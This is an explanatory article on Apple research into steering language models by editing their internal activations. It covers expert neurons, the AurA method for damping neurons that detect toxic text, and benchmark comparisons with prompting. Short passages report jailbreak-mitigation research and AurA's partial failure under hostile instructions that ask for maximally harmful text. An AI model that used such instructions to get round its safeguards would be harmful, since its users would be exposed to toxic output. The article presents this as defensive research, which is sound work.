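# Nicholas Apostoloff and Apple's research on steering generative models through their internal activations

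## Apostoloff's role and the case for intervening inside the model

Nicholas Apostoloff is a machine-learning researcher at Apple who, between 2020 and 2024, co-authored a series of papers on controlling generative models, which are neural networks that produce text or images. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or rewording its instructions. Apostoloff and colleagues instead used activation steering, which changes the numbers the network computes while producing an output, without retraining it.

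The Org's undated profile, *Nicholas Apostoloff*, lists Apostoloff as a Senior Machine Learning Manager at Apple since August 2015. It also lists an earlier doctorate in computer vision at Oxford and jobs in facial performance capture and agricultural robotics. That job title may have changed, but Apostoloff was evidently still at Apple in July 2026, when Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026) listed a workshop paper with Apostoloff as last author and no outside affiliation.

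Apostoloff is an author on all four papers in this line of work. He is third of three on the first two, after Xavier Suau and Luca Zappella. The team began in 2020 with expert units, neurons whose activity predicts whether a concept is present in the input. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) showed how forcing these neurons on changes the text. Apostoloff is fifth of seven authors on the other two papers. In *Whispering Experts* (2024), Suau, Pieter Delobelle, Katherine Metcalf, Armand Joulin, Apostoloff, Zappella and Pau Rodríguez introduced AurA, which turns down the neurons that detect toxic text. Activation Transport (AcT), by Rodríguez, Arno Blaas, Michal Klein, Zappella, Apostoloff, Marco Cuturi and Suau, moves activations from one distribution to another. Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2025* (2025)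 lists it as a spotlight poster.

Author order does not show who did what. Suau is the corresponding author on the 2022 paper and, with Delobelle, on AurA, so the ideas belong to the teams jointly. More recently, Apostoloff has been last author on several papers that measure social bias in language models. Suau, Rodríguez and Zappella have continued to work on control. Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026* (2026) lists their GenCtrl, a toolkit for testing how controllable a generative model is, and Apostoloff is not an author.

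### The shared premise and its vocabulary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To do this, it represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list x by a matrix of weights W and adds a second list b, which gives z = Wx + b. Each number in z is the output, or activation, of one neuron, also called a unit. The 2022 paper analysed 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019.

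All four papers start from the premise that a model trained only to predict text already represents concepts such as toxicity or gender in these activations, so that changing the activations changes what the model writes. Suau and colleagues put this formally in 2022. The probability of a sentence x, given that it should contain a concept c, factors as

p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) · p(x)

The first factor is a detector that scores how likely the sentence is to contain the concept, and the second keeps the sentence fluent. Some earlier methods, such as FUDGE, use a separately trained network as the detector. The Apple team hypothesized that the language model already contains a detector, which would make training one unnecessary.

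In this work, a concept is defined by a set of example sentences, each labelled as containing the concept or not. This lets the team handle concepts that are hard to define, and even separate two senses of one word, such as "note" for a reminder and "note" for a musical tone. For toxicity, the AurA team took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled Wikipedia comments. A weakness of this definition is that any difference between the two sets counts as part of the concept, including accidental differences in topic or style.

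Perplexity, one of two recurring measurements, captures how poorly a model predicts a given text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual token, so lower is better. Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, scored 6.24 on the AurA team's Wikipedia text, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. If perplexity jumps after an intervention, the intervention has damaged the model's general grasp of language. A steady perplexity doesn't prove that the model still works well, because a model can predict Wikipedia well and still ignore what a user asked for. The AurA team therefore added tests of common-sense reasoning.

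The other measurement is toxicity. Suau and colleagues had each model complete 5,000 prompts sampled from the 99,000 in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The dataset's creators had scored completions with Google's Perspective API, but that service is not public and may disappear, so the Apple team used a classifier built on RoBERTa, an openly available language model. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98, meaning that it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one 98% of the time. Its agreement with Perspective was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Toxicity figures from the AurA paper are therefore safer to compare with each other than with figures from papers that used Perspective.

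### From finding concepts to changing them

The premise came from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent language model, a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. It stood out when they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. Meanwhile, researchers studying image networks had matched individual units to visual concepts. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff credit the image work as their inspiration, but for language they needed a new definition of an expert unit and new ways to find and steer one.

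Other groups developed related methods, and the wider approach of reading and controlling a model through its internal representations is now called representation engineering. Its best-known methods differ mainly in where they act. ActAdd (activation addition) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, takes the difference between the activations and adds it back in while the model writes. CAA (contrastive activation addition) averages such differences over many pairs of examples and applies the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer of the model adds its output. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes ITI (inference-time intervention) as using contrasting samples to pick out the important attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and shifting only those. Expert units and AurA act on single neurons in the linear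 layers outside the attention blocks.

The AurA paper argues for intervening inside the model largely because of the cost and side effects of fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning requires gathering examples of the desired behaviour and paying for another round of training, which can harm the model's other abilities. Prompting costs almost nothing, but a hostile user can get round a prompt, and it can also degrade performance. AurA needs a couple of thousand labelled sentences and one pass of the model over them. Developers can then write the change permanently into the weights, so the model runs no slower than before. Unlike prompting, however, AurA requires access to the weights, so a customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface can prompt it but cannot change its activations.

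### What prompting leaves in place

The case for intervening inside the model would be weak if a good prompt removed unwanted behaviour just as well. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), with Apostoloff as last author, examined whether a model's stereotypes persist when it is prompted to do a task.

They tested four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They mainly used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either occupation. The team first measured "intrinsic" bias from each model's next-word probabilities. Then, without changing the weights, they gave the model the same sentences as multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples. For each occupation, they computed the rate at which the model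 chose it when the pronoun was male, minus the rate when it was female. The correlation ρ between the two sets of differences shows how much of the pattern carries over, with 1 as a perfect match.

ρ was at least 0.94 in every model. The earlier *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same minimum, and found that ρ stayed at 0.92 or above even with explicit prompts for gender equality or misogyny. The 2025 study also tested biases other than gender, using the question-answering test BBQ-lite. The minimum ρ was 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socio-economic status, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

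A high ρ describes the pattern of bias across occupations, not the amount. A plain prompt with no worked examples more than halved average bias in Llama 3 70B, from 21.96% to 9.88%, but ρ was still 0.94. Llama 3 8B improved less, from 36.87% to 27.79%, and only on sentences with one correct reading. Its bias on ambiguous sentences rose slightly, from 46.01% to 48.69%.

Prompts written specifically to reduce bias gave mixed results. On Llama 3 8B, an instruction to promote gender equality lowered average bias from 27.79% to 25.83%, while two methods that make the model re-examine its own answer raised it above 29%. A method that first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders cut bias to 5.67% and ρ to 0.69, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. With the same method, ρ stayed at 0.88 in the larger Llama, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. The team also tried asserting the reverse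 stereotype in the prompt (for instance, that all flutists are men), which turned the correlation negative in three models but left it at 0.87 in Falcon.

Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they conclude that developers should fix bias in the underlying model. They offer little evidence that intervening inside the model would do this. In an exploratory appendix, steering the few attention heads with the largest activation differences partly reduced bias. The study is good evidence that prompting does not reliably fix bias, but it barely tests whether steering works better.

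### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers outside Apple have compared the approaches, and prompting usually performs best. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used each method to work 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions from two 2024 Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so failure on any one lowers it sharply. The team separately tested how well most of the methods detect a concept.

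| Method | What it changes | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input text | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, through a trained edit | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | all weights | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along a trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
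| Difference-in-means | activations, along the average difference between examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations, along a direction learned without labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | activations, along the direction that best classifies | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it also works by altering activations, so fine-tuning and steering are less distinct than the ranking makes them look. Steering also trailed prompting by more on the larger model. ReFT-r1, the best steering method apart from LoReFT, scored 0.633 at its better layer against prompting's 0.698 on the small model, and 0.630 against 1.075 on the large one.

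The detection column matters most for the Apple premise, because expert units and AurA both select neurons by how well they detect a concept. The linear probe is among the best detectors in the table but nearly the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues chose sparse-autoencoder features by AUROC, steering got slightly worse. These AxBench results suggest that good detectors can be poor places to intervene, but they don't show that this is true of Apple's methods, because the team did not test AurA or AcT.

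A March 2026 benchmark shows more precisely where steering is weak. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set goals at three levels of detail, from a general attitude such as autonomy, to a way of expressing it, to the use of a particular word. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting averaged 3.10 across all levels on a scale of 0 to 4, and the best steering method, RePS, averaged 2.56. At the coarsest level the two approaches were close, with difference-in-means scoring 3.10 on personality traits and a plain prompt 2.99. When the goal was a specific word, difference-in-means scored only 0.05 and the prompt 3.17, which is unsurprising because a prompt can name the word. Toxicity is a broad quality of a text, closer to the coarse goals, so the low word-level score counts less against AurA than the averages suggest.

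Steering has improved since AxBench appeared. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA fine-tuning on that benchmark when labelled data guides the choice of features, though LoRA had trailed prompting there. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied why prompting does better and found that a prompt strongly shifts the activations of some tokens and hardly changes others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not follow. They trained a steering method to imitate prompts token by token, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Still, *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026) described prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is taken into account.

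AxBench and SteerEval, the March 2026 benchmark, both measure how well a method adds a concept. The methods in the Apple papers are also meant to remove concepts, sometimes while a user is trying to elicit them. Even if prompting is better at adding concepts, it may not be better at removing them.

### Use in Apple products

There is no public evidence that Apple uses expert units, AurA or AcT in its products. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) found stereotyped associations in summaries by Apple's on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, but the published findings do not mention steering. Apple has since shipped a 20-billion-parameter on-device model, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Simon (2026) notes in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that the company has disclosed little about it.

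## Expert units: finding neurons that detect a concept and forcing them on

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), Apple researchers Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff treated every neuron as a possible concept detector and measured how well its activation separates sentences that contain a concept from sentences that don't. They also showed a few samples of text steered with the best neurons. In 2022, Suau and colleagues focused on steering and measured its effects.

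### Searching for experts

For each of 1,641 concepts, the team collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and 100 to 1,000 negative sentences that don't. The sentences came from OneSec, a set of Wikipedia sentences in which one keyword is labeled with its meaning. For 1,344 of the concepts, called "sense" concepts, the negative sentences lack the keyword, so a neuron can tell the two sets apart just by reacting to the word. For the other 297, called "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences use the same word with a different meaning.

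The team then runs every sentence through the model. A neuron produces one activation per token, and the team keeps only the highest, so each sentence gets one number regardless of length. They rank the sentences by that number, highest first, and score the ranking by average precision (AP). At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of sentences so far that contain the concept, and recall is the share of all the concept's sentences found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision at each sentence that contains the concept. For example, if five sentences rank in the order yes, yes, no, yes, no, where "yes" means the sentence contains the concept, precision at the three yeses is 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is about 0.92. A perfect detector scores 1. A neuron unrelated to the concept scores about the share of positive sentences in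 the set, so AP has no fixed chance level, unlike AUROC.

Finally, the team ranks all the neurons by AP and takes the top k as the expert units. For GPT-2 and a concept with 1,500 sentences, the whole search takes about 37 seconds on one graphics processor.

In RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 221,184 neurons in the layers searched, the median sense concept had 7 neurons with an AP of at least 0.95. Homographs were much harder to detect. In each of the ten models tested, fewer than 6% of them had a neuron with an AP of 0.985 or more.

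The search also shows which concepts share neurons. The top 1% of neurons for "chair" as furniture overlapped heavily with those for "table" and "bed", while those for "chair" as a professorship overlapped with those for "fellow" and "director". In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), another Apple team, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, compared such overlaps with people's ratings of how similar two words are. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model, the correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between human raters. Single-word embeddings, the usual basis for such comparisons, reached at most 0.25.

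Suau and colleagues also made a bolder claim in the 2020 paper, that expert units indicate how good a model is. They defined a model's "concept expertise" as the percentage of the 1,641 concepts for which it has at least one neuron with an AP above a very high threshold (0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs). They compared this with published scores on standard language-understanding tests and found an average r² of 0.833, against 0.408 for model size. But each correlation rests on at most five models: two sizes of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large and XLM. The team also chose the AP thresholds to maximise this correlation. They checked that the thresholds held up across different subsets of the tests, but used the same few models each time. The result is suggestive at best, and the later steering work doesn't depend on it.

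### Forcing the experts on

To bring a concept c into the text, the 2022 method overwrites the activations of the top k experts while the model writes. Suau and colleagues call the operation do(c, k), borrowing the notation for interventions from research on causality:

do(c, k): z_m := E[z_m | c is present], for every neuron m among the top k

The intervention is blunt: it fixes each expert's output at its average over the sentences that contain the concept, regardless of the model's input. Because the team recorded only the maximum for each sentence, an expert that normally peaks on a word or two now stays near its peak at every word. Activation Transport later replaced the fixed value with a learned mapping.

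The method is based on a formula in the 2022 paper that multiplies a concept detector, p(y = c | x), by a fluency term, p(x). The team interprets this as a case of Geoffrey Hinton's 1999 "product of experts", in which each expert is a whole probability model, not a neuron, and a sentence has to satisfy every expert. Raising k should strengthen the detector's influence and hardly change fluency, as long as k is tiny compared with the number of neurons. If k grows too large, the output loses fluency and stops being language. The formula is Bayes' rule, which holds for any language model, so it can't show that these particular neurons act as the detector. The evidence for that has to come from what happens when the team forces them on.

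The team's main illustration uses GPT-2 Large, the prompt "Once upon a time" and the concept "bird". With no intervention, the model generated text about a friend who taught high school English. With 40 expert units forced on, the text mentioned treasures and a horse but no bird. At 60 it included an "invasion of house sparrows", and at 80 it described ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". At 200 it degenerated into "bird bird bird". Those 200 neurons are 0.048% of the 414,720 in the search, so a very small part of the network can dominate the output. The useful range was narrow, and the sentences were odd even within it.

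The method can distinguish between senses of the same word. When the team forced the experts for "lead" as a metal, the text mentioned nickel, zinc and copper, and when they forced those for "lead" in a race, it described someone rising to a podium. Results are poor when a concept has no good detector. The best neuron for one sense of "work" had an AP of only 0.85, compared with more than 0.999 for "smoke" and "gold". Forcing 40 of the "work" experts produced a passage about an ancient palace, and by 100 the model was repeating "work" without having written a sensible sentence about it.

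A better test of the ranking compared the top 30 experts with lower-ranked groups of 30 and with random groups. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the top 30 experts for "man" gave the highest probability of "he", and for "The doctor said that", the top 30 for "woman" gave the highest probability of "she". The effect generally weakened further down the ranking but strengthened again for neurons 121–150 in one case and 91–120 in the other. In this test, which covered only two prompts, AP therefore found useful neurons but missed some.

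### Equal odds for "he" and "she"

The 2022 paper's main experiment used expert units to correct gender bias in GPT-2 Medium. The team combined occupations with sentence openings to make 1,037 contexts, such as "The nurse said that". For each context, they forced on between 0 and 300 experts for "woman" or "man" and generated 100 continuations at each setting. They then looked for the parity point, where "she" or "her" is as likely as "he" or "his".

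Every context reached parity, with a median of about 15 experts for "woman" and 4 for "man". The team compared the method with FUDGE and PPLM-BoW, which nudges the model's internal state towards a list of words. They measured fluency by computing the perplexity of the generated text under the original GPT.

| Method | How it steers | Median perplexity at parity, "woman" | Median perplexity at parity, "man" |
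|---|---|---|---|
| Expert units | fixes the top k neurons | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | adjusts word probabilities with a separate network | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | shifts the internal state by gradients | 288.2 | 262.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours expert units. Suau and colleagues used hundreds of example sentences to find them, but gave each of the other two methods a single target word, "woman" or "man". FUDGE reached parity largely by writing that word, with a probability above 0.9 in the harder contexts. The team acknowledges that a richer word list might have improved both of the other methods, but notes that it isn't obvious how to choose one.

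Contexts with a stronger initial bias needed more experts. When results were averaged by occupation, the correlation between the initial gap (the probability of "she" minus that of "he") and the number of experts at parity was −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". For FUDGE the figures were −0.76 and −0.10. Of the 16 contexts that needed more than 20 "man" experts, 15 were about nurses. Warriors and priests were among the occupations that needed the most "woman" experts. The reported parity points are specific to each context, and a k that balances "nurse" may be far too strong for an occupation with little initial bias. A developer therefore has to guess the right k for a new context, and the correlation could help with that.

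Pronoun parity also doesn't measure what the sentence says about the person. At k = 30 the model continued "The warrior desired that" with "she could be with her lover" and "she may be able to bear children". The team presents these continuations as evidence that the text stays grammatical. They are grammatical, but they replace one stereotype with another. The test covers only two sets of pronouns, and it doesn't check whether the model still performs other tasks properly.

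### Limits of the search and the intervention

Suau and colleagues list the example data as a limitation, since the method can capture a concept only as well as the example sentences define it. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested part of this on GPT-2 by repeating the search eight times with different random samples of sentences. The sets of experts overlapped by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using more than 300 positive sentences brought little further gain. The search is therefore fairly stable across random samples, though resampling can't reveal a flaw that runs through the whole pool of sentences.

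Other researchers have changed how the search summarises activations and ranks neurons. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons specific to one language. They averaged activations over the sentence instead of taking the maximum, because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout. They also selected the neurons with the lowest AP, which the original ranking ignores, on the hypothesis that a neuron that becomes less active in the presence of a language is just as informative. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025), from Apple, reports that fixing language experts at their mean activation made almost all the target languages more likely, but perplexity rose with the number of neurons fixed.

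The second admitted limit is that choosing the top k experts one at a time treats them as independent. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, give good reason to doubt that they are. They looked for small sets of neurons that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without showing it any examples. Even among the 16 neurons with the highest predicted benefit, some lowered the score of the right answer when changed alone, and the best setting for one neuron depended on the setting of another. Their method adjusts the whole set together over many steps. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in the attention heads beat a standard steering vector and often matched a prompt with ten worked examples. They didn't test sets chosen by AP, but their result supports the 2022 paper's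 suggestion that joint selection would work better.

A more basic problem is that controlling a concept inside the model doesn't guarantee control of the output. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) applied the 2020 search to chat models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using 60 questionnaire items about the "Big Five" personality traits. They forced the neurons for one trait up and those for another down. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The trait name the model wrote changed less, by up to roughly 50%, and sometimes changed to an untargeted third trait. These changes also required forcing 30% of the neurons, compared with a few dozen neurons in the gender experiment. Sixty items is a small sample, but the gap between internal state and output fits the AxBench finding that components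 that detect a concept well can be poor places to steer it.

The third limit is that Suau and colleagues could not remove a concept by setting its experts to zero. They reported this in 2022 without figures and measured it two years later in the AurA paper.

### Whether single neurons are the right unit

The expert-unit method relies on the assumption that a single neuron can represent a concept. Many interpretability researchers came to doubt this because neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In one famous case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

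If superposition is common, high AP is only limited evidence that a neuron responds to a single concept. A neuron might separate bird sentences from the negative examples perfectly and still respond to another topic that appears in neither set. Forcing it on would then bring in that topic too.

Superposition led researchers to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best evidence for them from Apple comes from Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, including Suau and Rodríguez, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). They cite superposition as a reason why existing defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) also damage its normal behaviour. Their method finds the features that change when a jailbreak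 surrounds a harmful request and shifts them back. Across four models and thirteen attacks, it balanced safety and usefulness better than CAA and the linear version of Activation Transport, two methods that shift the original activations. Those two methods change all the activations in a layer, so the result supports sparse features over dense steering but provides little evidence about steering a few well-chosen neurons.

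In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. In his account, neurons mostly gather related meanings during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He acknowledged that this number depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

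In Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activates the neuron or is random text. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen's expert layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. ("Expert" here refers to the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of them.) In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

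These researchers study the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, while Apple searched four kinds of linear layer. This difference matters less than it might, because the 2020 team found most of the concepts it detected in GPT-2 Large in the layer that feeds those hidden units.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If other concepts are spread out in the same way, that would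 help explain why zeroing a few experts failed in 2022.

The second part, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is closer to Apple's practical aims. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using descriptions of what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and they steered about as well as trained methods. That is encouraging for single-neuron steering, and it points to a gap in Apple's search, because AP measures only what activates a neuron, and two neurons with the same AP can affect the text very differently.

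*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai (2026), disputes that neurons are so tidy. It repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is a serious problem for explaining everything a model does neuron by neuron, but a smaller one for the expert-unit method, which only needs a few neurons with a strong and specific effect. The post doesn't test the 90% estimate either, though inneratom-ai plans to.

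Using directions in activation space instead of neurons wouldn't guarantee that each unit represents a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that makes a model perform four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt advises researchers to expect a network to process any intervention in complex ways, and to rely on strong evaluations of the intervention's effect on behaviour.

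## AurA: turning down the neurons that detect toxic text

In the AurA paper, Suau and colleagues started from the problem left over from 2022, that zeroing expert units did not remove a concept.

### From zeroing to damping

The team searched for experts much as before, but scored each neuron by AUROC instead of average precision. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The two scores worked about equally well for choosing neurons.

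They first zeroed the top k neurons in MPT-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. With a small, well-chosen k, toxicity fell from 0.333 to 0.290. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, perplexity climbed and toxicity started to rise too. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 drove perplexity from 5.98 to more than 1,000. The team hypothesizes that a neuron stuck at a fixed value no longer passes on information about the context, and that the model breaks down when too many neurons are stuck.

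Their next method, DAMP, multiplies the activations of the top k neurons by a constant α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, each activation is half its normal size but still varies with the input, and the model tolerated this in about 4,000 neurons. The best combination of k and α cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Damping randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the ranking finds neurons that matter for toxic output. However, developers have to search for both k and α again for every model.

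### The AurA rule

AurA, short for "AUROC adaptation", gives each neuron m its own α:

α_m = 1 − 2(AUROC_m − 0.5) if AUROC_m is above 0.5, and α_m = 1 otherwise

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, has an α of 1 and keeps its full activation. An AUROC of 0.75 gives an α of 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.9 gives 0.2. A perfect detector would keep none of its activation, but the best detectors in the models tested kept roughly 20% to 30%.

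This removes the need to tune k and α, because the 0.5 threshold determines which neurons to change and each neuron's AUROC determines by how much. The rule can cover so many neurons because it barely changes the weak detectors. With the team's 2,500 Jigsaw sentences, a neuron unrelated to toxicity will usually have an AUROC within about 0.015 of 0.5 by chance. AurA then reduces its activation by at most about 3%, while DAMP at α = 0.5 would halve it.

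To make the change permanent, developers multiply the m-th row of the weight matrix W and the m-th entry of the bias vector b by α_m, which scales neuron m's activation for every input.

### Results on seven models

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven models from 2019 to 2023, with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity score is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For zeroing, the team reported the best k that kept the rise in perplexity below 2.

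| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, tuned zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity change, tuned zeroing | Perplexity change, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | −0.17 | −0.96 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
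| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | +1.94 | +1.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | +0.54 | +0.72 |

AurA reduced toxicity most on Mistral 7B, by a factor of 2.2. It was most effective on harmless prompts, where Mistral's score fell from 0.283 to 0.088. On toxic prompts the score fell only from 0.738 to 0.486, so nearly half of them still produced something toxic within 25 attempts. On HONEST, which tests for hurtful words in a model's completions, the reductions were smaller, by factors of 1.2 to 1.6.

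Tuned zeroing did better than AurA on the two newest designs, cutting toxicity by a factor of 2.9 on Llama 2 and 3.7 on Mistral. On Mistral it also raised perplexity less. The team points to the SwiGLU layers that these two models use and the other five don't, in which the output of one set of neurons multiplies that of another. Later models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also use SwiGLU, so these two results may be a better guide to how AurA compares with zeroing today. Tuned DAMP also beat AurA on MPT-7B, cutting toxicity by a factor of 2.3 compared with AurA's 1.8, though it raised perplexity more. AurA's advantage is that it works reasonably well on every model without tuning.

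### The cost to other abilities

The paper gives the average rise in perplexity on non-toxic text as 1.39 in one place and 0.59 in another, but its results for individual models average 0.44.

The team also ran five question-answering tests of common sense and general knowledge. AurA left the average score almost unchanged on Mistral and Llama 2, whereas zeroing lowered Llama 2's average by about 4 points. On Falcon 7B, AurA lowered the average by 2.4 points. Falcon lost 15.5 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but gained 5.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Part of the TriviaQA loss came from wordier answers, because the scoring accepts "Baltimore" but rejects "The Orioles come from Baltimore." Counting such answers as correct reduces the loss to about 9 points.

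Human annotators compared continuations from each model with and without AurA, using 100 prompts per model and five annotators per pair. They judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%. But they also judged the AurA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. On Llama 2, they found the original more coherent in 50% of cases and the AurA version more coherent in 7%, even though the model's average test score had barely changed.

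### AurA combined with prompts

The team next compared AurA with prompting on Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions. AurA alone cut the model's toxicity from 0.385 to 0.175, a factor of 2.2. Eleven instructions to be polite or harmless, placed before the text the model had to continue, cut toxicity by an average factor of only 1.28 on their own and 2.35 when combined with AurA, so AurA was responsible for most of the combined effect. In AxBench, prompting was better than steering at adding concepts, but on this model AurA was clearly better than prompting at removing toxicity. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

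Twelve other instructions were hostile or contradictory. With ten of them, AurA brought toxicity below the level of the unmodified model with no instruction. For example, "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice" raised toxicity to 0.684, and AurA lowered it to 0.272. Toxicity stayed high with the other two. It fell only from 0.767 to 0.697 when the instruction asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", and from 0.860 to 0.612 when it asked for text "as harmful and unethical as possible". Suau and colleagues suggest that the Jigsaw sentences may not capture what "unethical" and "foolish" mean. All twelve instructions were plain requests, so the test provides little evidence of how AurA would perform against carefully engineered jailbreaks.

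### Tests outside Apple

The most informative outside test of AurA used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that takes both images and text. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) prompted the model to describe images in offensive language, and about 45% of its answers were harmful without any intervention. AurA, with α values calculated from text alone, cut this to 6%, but 161 of the 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, and the model kept only 78.7% of its score on a general test of image understanding. When they applied the same rule with α values calculated from paired images and text, the harmful rate was again 6%, but only three answers were that short, and the model kept 92.9% of its score. AurA's rule therefore works outside Apple's experiments, but its side effects depend heavily on whether the example data resembles the model's inputs.

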